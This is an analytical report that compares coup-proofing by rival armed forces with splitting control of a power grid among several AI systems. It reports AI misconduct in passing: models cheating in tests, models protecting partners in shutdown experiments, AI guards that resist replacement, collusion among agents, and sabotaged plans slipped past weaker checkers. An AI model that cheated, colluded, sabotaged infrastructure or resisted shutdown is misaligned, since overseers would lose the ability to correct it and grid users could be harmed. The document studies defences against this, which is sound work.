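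The effect on coup risk seems to depend on the kind of force. When De Bruin analysed each kind separately, she found that new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. Her case studies fit this only in part. The rulers of Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police and stayed in power. Soldiers overthrew Mali's president, who had built up a militia, and Ghana's president, who had built up a presidential guard.

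A ruler may still gain from creating a second force even if doing so provokes coup attempts. In a hypothetical example, half of attempts succeed without a second force and 30% succeed with one.

| | Attempts per century | Successful coups | Failed coups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second force | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Second force, attempts unchanged | 4 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Second force, attempts up by half | 6 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
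| Second force, attempts doubled | 8 | 2.4 | 5.6 |

With these figures, the second force reduces successful coups unless attempts rise by more than two thirds. Failed coups become more common in every row, and they also do harm. De Bruin notes that rulers who survive a coup often use it to justify repression, as Turkey's president did after the 2016 coup attempt.

### Why other studies disagree

Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) reached nearly the opposite result in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*. Using data for 1975 to 1999, they found that dividing the military reduced coup attempts up to the point where a country had about two equally strong forces. Beyond that, attempts became more likely. They found no solid evidence that division affected whether coups succeeded.

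Part of the disagreement probably comes from what researchers count. A common measure weights each force by its share s of the country's troops:

effective number of forces = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

Two equal forces count as 2, while a force with 80% of the troops and another with 20% count as about 1.5. Quinlivan's list of major units in the late 1990s gives rough scores for his three countries. Saudi Arabia had nine regular brigades and eight in the National Guard, or almost exactly 2. Iraq had 18 regular divisions and six in the Republican Guard, or 1.6, and Syria had nine regular divisions and two others, or 1.4. None of the three regimes had fallen to a coup in decades, so an even balance can't have been essential.

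This measure uses only the size of each force, so it would count two armies under one general as two forces. Similarly, an owner who looked only at how much of the grid each AI system controlled would count two copies of one model as two systems. De Bruin's data on who commands each force come closer to measuring independence.

An earlier global study, Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012), used data from 1961 to 2000 and concluded that counterbalancing works. According to Sudduth, that result came from the relative size of the forces. Larger paramilitary forces relative to the army were associated with fewer coup attempts and fewer successes, but the number of effective forces made no difference to either.

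Other researchers doubt that any of this makes rulers much safer. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013 and argues that sophisticated measures give rulers more time in power, but that the risk of a coup remains high however long they stay. In a review of De Bruin's book, Jerg Gutmann of the University of Hamburg writes that his own research left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He wanted to see whether her finding about failed attempts would hold up with other measures of counterbalancing. Her finding is not settled until someone shows that it does, but it seems the most informative one available, mainly because her data are detailed.

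### When the counterweight is the danger

A presidential guard strong enough to stop a coup can also carry one out. Cameroon's Republican Guard tried to overthrow President Paul Biya in 1984, and the regular army put down the revolt. Niger's presidential guard overthrew the president in 2023. A month later, Gabon's Republican Guard overthrew President Ali Bongo, four years after the gendarmerie had saved him from a coup attempt.

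In Sudan, the force that served as a counterweight to the army first abandoned the president and then fought the army for control of the country. President Omar al-Bashir's government created the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) in 2013 out of militias that had fought for it in Darfur. Their commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, answered to Bashir rather than to the army's generals, and the force had its own income, partly from gold. In April 2019, after months of mass protests, the generals removed Bashir. The RSF did not defend him, and Dagalo became deputy head of the military council that took over.

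The two forces joined again in October 2021 to overthrow the government they had been sharing with civilians. Having two armed forces did not prevent a seizure of power on either occasion, because both commanders expected to benefit.

Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) fell out over how quickly to merge. Under a December 2022 agreement, the RSF was to become part of the army. The army wanted this to take about two years, while the RSF wanted ten. Fighting began in Khartoum on 15 April 2023, and each side accused the other of starting it. The army recovered the capital in 2025, but the RSF captured El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur, that October. By then the war had driven more than ten million people from their homes.

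Russia's Wagner group is a less typical case. It was a private military company that the state paid to fight in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries, and nobody had assigned it to protect the government from the army. Russia already had a National Guard that reported to the president. But Wagner had heavy weapons and a separate command, and its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, was feuding publicly with the defence minister.

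In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered Wagner and similar groups to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Prigozhin refused. On 24 June his men took over a military headquarters in the southern city of Rostov-on-Don, almost without resistance, and sent an armed column towards Moscow. They shot down several Russian military aircraft on the way. The column turned back that evening after the president of Belarus negotiated a deal. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later.

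He said he wanted to remove the military leadership, not the president, so this may have been a mutiny rather than a coup attempt. Either way, hardly any other units joined him, and few tried to stop him before the column neared Moscow. Soldiers would behave this way if they were waiting to see who would win. The column never reached the capital, so we don't know whether the forces guarding the city would have fought.

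Both conflicts followed an attempt to bring a separate force under the army's control. A second force may keep the peace for years and become most dangerous when somebody tries to abolish it. The timing of such a force's creation may also matter. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025), which examines how failed coups affect counterbalancing in autocracies, argues that timing is essential to the strategy's success.

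De Bruin found a similar danger in coups generally. Few coup attempts lead to civil war, but armed counterweights make that more likely. She compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that turned into a civil war. Willingness to resist can defeat a coup, but it can also prolong the fighting if neither side wins quickly.

### The cost in war

Dividing an army also tends to make it worse at fighting foreign enemies. Sudduth's review explains that rulers who fear a coup promote officers for loyalty instead of skill, move them often so that they can't build a following, and stop units from training together. They also divert money from the first force to the second. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) found in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* that the more an attacker had protected itself against coups relative to the defender,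 the more soldiers it lost for each one it killed.

Iraq had this problem in its war with Iran. It kept the Republican Guard out of the invasion of September 1980 because the Guard's job was to prevent coups. When the attack on the city of Khorramshahr stalled, the government sent in the Guard but ordered one Guard unit back to the capital to protect the regime. Iraq also had a party militia, the Popular Army, which may have reached 650,000 men. It had little training and few heavy weapons, and according to Quinlivan it often collapsed when Iranian forces attacked.

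Saddam and the Asad family both had strong protection against their own officers, and neither lost power in a coup. A US-led invasion removed Saddam in 2003, and rebels drove out Asad's son Bashar in 2024.

### A guard that wants to survive

On the example grid, a second AI system with the ability to stop the first could make a takeover less likely to succeed, but it could also lead to conflict between the two. If each could cut off the other's access to the equipment, a false accusation might lead both to do so, and the region could lose electricity even though neither had tried to seize anything. Engineers could reduce this risk by letting each system block the other's actions but reserving the ability to disconnect a system for themselves.

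A presidential guard resists a coup largely because it wants to survive as an organization. The RSF and Wagner had the same motive when they refused to come under army command. An AI system that opposed plotters because they might shut it down would have just as much reason to oppose engineers who wanted to replace it. Owners would therefore need a system to counter plotters that does so for another reason, such as training that rewards it for exposing plots, and that still lets its operators switch it off.

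## What does splitting control cost, and how could independence be secured?

Splitting control among AI systems requires several strong developers, which gives thieves more targets and may leave each developer less time for safety work. It also slows decisions and is more expensive. Owners can avoid much of the delay by agreeing on emergency plans in advance. Making the systems independent is harder, because it requires information that only the developers have, and most of the proposed measures are still untested on infrastructure.

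### One project or several?

Some people would rather have a single, heavily guarded project build the most advanced AI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this idea. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.

Competing companies may rush and neglect safety to stay ahead. A single project would have no Western rival, so it might find it easier to pause at a dangerous moment. Thieves would also have fewer security systems to attack, and a government could give the project the best protection available. Suppose a single project has a 5% chance of having its model stolen. If there were five projects with independent risks, each would have to cut its risk to about 1% to keep the chance of any theft at 5%. The same arithmetic applies to the chance that some developer trains a model that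 turns against people.

Splitting control reduces only part of this danger. A thief who stole one of the models on the example grid could study how to fool that lineage, but the others could still outvote it. Someone who wanted AI to help design a weapon, however, would need only one stolen model.

Forethought doubts that a single AI project would be as safe as it sounds. China might respond by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the model. A large enough project could have more staff and buildings to infiltrate than several smaller ones combined. Competition can also improve safety by giving developers a reason to scrutinise one another's systems.

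The main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, so insiders could more easily plant a secret loyalty in the AI. A government could impose checks and balances, but Forethought asks what would stop the project from ignoring them once it had enormous power. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would probably do more harm than good, though it is very unsure.

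One compromise is for a single project to train the model and for many companies to adapt it and sell access. This would restore some competition, but it would be a poor way to split control, because every system that a power grid's owners, for example, could buy would have the same base weights.

Buying AI systems from existing developers adds little to the dangers of having many projects, but a government that paid new developers to catch up, so that owners had more lineages to choose from, would directly increase those dangers.

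### Too few strong lineages

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as within a few months of one another in the capabilities that matter most. Three comparable lineages are just enough to tolerate a bad one if a trusted device counts the votes. Without such a device, the grid needs a fourth lineage, which may well be weaker.

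It may also be less trustworthy. In Gray Swan's tests, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of its runs, far more often than the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An owner would be unwise to ignore a gap that large, although cheating on a task isn't the same as helping to seize a grid.

Adding a lineage that is likely enough to be compromised can cancel the benefit of voting. Suppose three lineages have one vote each, two votes are enough to act, and two of the lineages each have an independent 5% chance of being compromised. The table shows how the risk depends on the third lineage's chance of being compromised.

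| Remaining lineage's chance of being compromised | Chance that at least two are compromised |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 7.9% |

If the third lineage's risk is 50%, the three lineages together are exactly as risky as one of the good ones alone. If p is the risk for each good lineage, the chance of losing the vote is p² + 2p(1 − p) × ½, which simplifies to p. Above 50%, the owners would be safer relying on a single good lineage, so they shouldn't admit a supplier just to reach the required number.

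There could also be fewer comparable systems to choose from. Cotra warns that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a company's lead of a few months could become a huge gap in ability, and people might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". Keeping several companies at similar levels of ability would prevent this, but she thinks it would be hard to arrange and would leave less room for safety work.

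She prefers two other rules. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally and train their models to obey the law instead of the company. The sales rule would help a grid's owners directly, because their checkers would not lag behind a model that some developer kept to itself. Both rules would need an outside body to verify compliance.

### Can a weaker system check a stronger one?

Checking a plan is often easier than writing it. A weaker checker can run a switching plan through a physical simulation of the grid, which applies the same physics however cleverly the plan is written. The checker is more likely to miss a harm that the simulation doesn't cover, for example if a new relay setting fails only in a rare kind of storm.

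A lot depends on how the engineers respond when the checker catches a sabotaged plan. Suppose it catches 80% of them. If the engineers reject those plans but keep using the planner, a planner that tries ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one through. If they disconnect the planner the first time it is caught, that chance falls to 20%. But sound planners also make mistakes, so the engineers would need a way to tell sabotage from error, or they would keep disconnecting sound planners.

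Owners could also require the stronger system to break its plans into steps that the weaker one can follow. They would lose some of the benefit of the stronger system, since its best plans may be the hardest to follow.

### Which rule for which action?

Besides majority votes and unanimity, the owners could use a single veto, under which an action goes ahead unless some system objects. If a system doesn't answer, the action is blocked under unanimity but can go ahead under a veto. An attacker who could cut six systems off from the network could therefore get any action approved under a veto rule with the one that remained.

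Suppose the grid urgently needs to act. Each uncompromised system has an independent 10% chance of not answering in time and otherwise votes yes, while a compromised system votes no. The table gives the chance that the grid acts in time.

| Rule | No system compromised | One compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (four of seven) | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Five of seven | 97.4% | 88.6% |
| Unanimity | 47.8% | 0% |
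| Single veto | 100% | 0% |

A slow network would delay several systems at once, so the real figures for the voting rules would probably be worse. Unanimity is useless in an emergency, even when every system is sound. If a decision can wait until tomorrow, the owners can resend the question to any system that did not respond.

Any of these rules can fail to produce a decision, so the owners also need a default, which should be the safest option for that kind of action. A reasonable set of rules for the seven systems might look like this.

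| Action | Time available | Who decides | If there is no decision in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granting access or installing a new model | Days | All seven systems, though engineers can overrule a refusal after review | Nothing changes |
| Taking a line out for repair | Hours | Five of seven, and any objection sends the plan to an engineer | The line stays in service |
| Rerouting power after losing a line | Up to 30 minutes | Four of seven, if a trusted device counts the votes | Engineers use a prepared plan |
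| Setting dispatch | Five minutes | One system, within limits the others have approved | Conventional software takes over |
| Shedding load to stop a collapse | Seconds | Automatic relays | The relays need no decision |
| Disconnecting a suspect AI system | Minutes | Engineers alone | The system's permissions expire within hours |

The fastest emergencies leave no time for a vote, so the AI systems and the engineers can vote on the relay settings months earlier, when any objection can delay the decision without causing harm. The blackout in Spain and Portugal showed that these settings have to cover more than one kind of emergency. Only the engineers control disconnection, so that two AI systems can't fight each other as rival armed forces have.

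### Expense and blame

If seven models judge every plan, computing costs roughly seven times as much as with one model. Testing may cost more than computing. Seven systems form 21 groups of five, any of which could approve a harmful action together. If four developers each released three new versions a year, the owners would have to repeat their joint tests twelve times a year or run the grid on combinations they had never tested. Partition costs less to run because only one system handles each decision, but no other system checks that decision.

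Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. If five systems from four vendors approve a plan that blacks out a city, each vendor can argue that the others' systems approved it too. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a similar problem with collusion, where an audit may show that a group of agents colluded but not which agent or training choice caused it.

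The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes banks and other financial firms fully responsible for meeting their legal obligations, whichever technology suppliers they use. A similar rule for grids would give owners a strong reason to ask whether their systems are independent, though it wouldn't give them a way to find out.

### What the rules on suppliers already require

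DORA is one of the more developed sets of rules on depending on too few suppliers. It requires financial firms to keep a register of all their technology contracts. Before signing a contract for an important service, they must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether they already depend on it or "closely connected" suppliers. They must also weigh alternatives, such as using several suppliers, and have tested plans for leaving a supplier without disrupting their business.

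The articles on supplier risk and critical suppliers set no limit on any supplier's share, so a bank that considers the alternatives may still use one company for everything. The rules also cover contracts and subcontractors rather than training, so those articles would not require a bank to find out whether two AI vendors with no business connection had built on the same published base weights.

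The registers were still useful to supervisors, who started from them when choosing which suppliers were critical to the whole financial system, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). No single bank could have identified these suppliers alone. Grid owners would similarly need to pool their records of base models and teacher models, because a flaw they share with neighbouring grids could disable the help they need to restart.

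The supervisors named 19 critical suppliers in November 2025. Officials meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to come under direct supervision too, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

It is too early to say whether DORA makes finance safer. Walker reports in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026) that outside suppliers caused a third of technology failures. This confirms that finance depends on these suppliers but doesn't show that the rules reduce that dependence. Clancy and Pielichata report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (2026) that European control over American cloud companies may also be limited.

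### Finding out where a model came from

Idowu and colleagues propose that platforms require documentation of each agent's design, including its training data sources. If a model's weights are published, developers would also disclose how they fine-tuned it. A grid's owners would also need to know each agent's base model, its teacher models and any AI that helped train it.

A vendor could give false answers or not know the true ones. People also don't agree on when a modified model counts as a new one. Idowu and colleagues describe a developer who gets around a penalty on "Model A" by changing 1% of its parameters and releasing it as "Model A.1". The same method could make one lineage look like two. Buyers can partly check for this by comparing models' mistakes. A pair that gives the same wrong answer nearly every time deserves a closer look, whatever the vendors say.

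### Testing the systems together

Owners could give all seven systems the same sabotaged plans and count how often at least five approve. If that never happened in 3,000 independent test cases, they could be 95% confident that the rate on cases of that kind was below about 0.1%. The figure comes from a standard rule of thumb for tests with no failures, which divides three by the number of trials.

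Researchers have measured joint failures on exam-style questions, so the method works, but those results don't transfer to switching plans. Idowu and colleagues suggest starting in a simulation, then running a small pilot before full use. For a grid, the pilot could cover one district that can run on its own. Even a perfect score would not rule out a hidden trigger.

### Capping shares and separating hosts

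The example grid can survive two compromised systems, so no lineage should supply more than two of its seven voters. This cap works only if the information about lineages is correct. Without a cap, a single lineage can come to dominate, as one client may have done on Ethereum.

When control is divided by function, limiting how many parts one lineage may hold isn't enough, because some parts matter far more than others, above all the one that grants access. Owners would have to decide which combinations of functions no single lineage may hold and, if possible, not let any AI system grant access.

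Separate hosting is the easiest condition to check, because a contract names the data centre, but it is still easy to get wrong. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among the 19 suppliers that European supervisors consider critical. All three also develop AI models. Two systems of different lineages might therefore run in a cloud owned by the developer of a third, and an intruder in that company could reach all three systems.

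### Rotation, mixing and rewards for informers

Public agencies rotate inspectors so that none gets too close to the people they inspect. Idowu and colleagues propose doing the same with AI by periodically changing model versions, working partners and overseers. This might help, because models in the shutdown experiments were most protective of partners they had worked well with before. But a new system has no experience of the grid, and every replacement is another chance to install a compromised one. Rotating among models with the same base weights would break up partnerships but leave any shared flaw in place.

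They also recommend mixing models from different providers, but the evidence for this is weak. The pricing experiments they cite, by Keppo and colleagues, mainly used one family of language models, and Lee's mixed markets showed no significant overall difference.

The evidence for penalties is better, but it comes from a much simpler setting. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation by Chica and colleagues in which basic learning programs set prices. Penalising any program that charged more than the market average sharply reduced collusion, and a large enough penalty brought it close to zero. That rule works because high prices are easy to see, whereas a plot to seize a power grid has no such obvious sign.

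Rewarding informers is still mostly theoretical. Banerjee's 2023 proposal would guarantee the income of the first seller to break a price-fixing arrangement, but pay out only if the others retaliated. If the guarantee works, every seller wants to defect first and nobody has to pay. On a grid, the owners might promise that a system won't lose its place for reporting a plot it had joined. Idowu and colleagues point out that agents could exploit such a scheme by filing false reports, or by taking turns to collude and confess.

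### Running without AI

In their December 2026 resilience agenda for AI in American infrastructure, Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving people fewer chances to step in while something is going wrong or to reverse it later. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with. They mainly advise building in resilience now, because changing course later may be too difficult or expensive.

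AI depends on electricity, water and telecommunications. If a grid needed AI to restart, it could stay down after a blackout because the data centres running that AI would have no power. A fallback should therefore rely on crews, simple controls and communications that work without AI or the public network.

Having crews restart the grid without AI is the best-tested measure, since they did this after blackouts long before anyone used AI for it. But crews could forget how. DORA's requirement to test exit plans suggests a remedy. Each district could run without its AI systems for a day every few months, in mild weather when mistakes would do little harm. New York audited its utilities' use of AI and cited a risk in their "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

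Owners who can run the grid by hand for a few days can disconnect a whole lineage of AI systems on suspicion. Otherwise, they would have to keep using a system they no longer trusted until they found a replacement.
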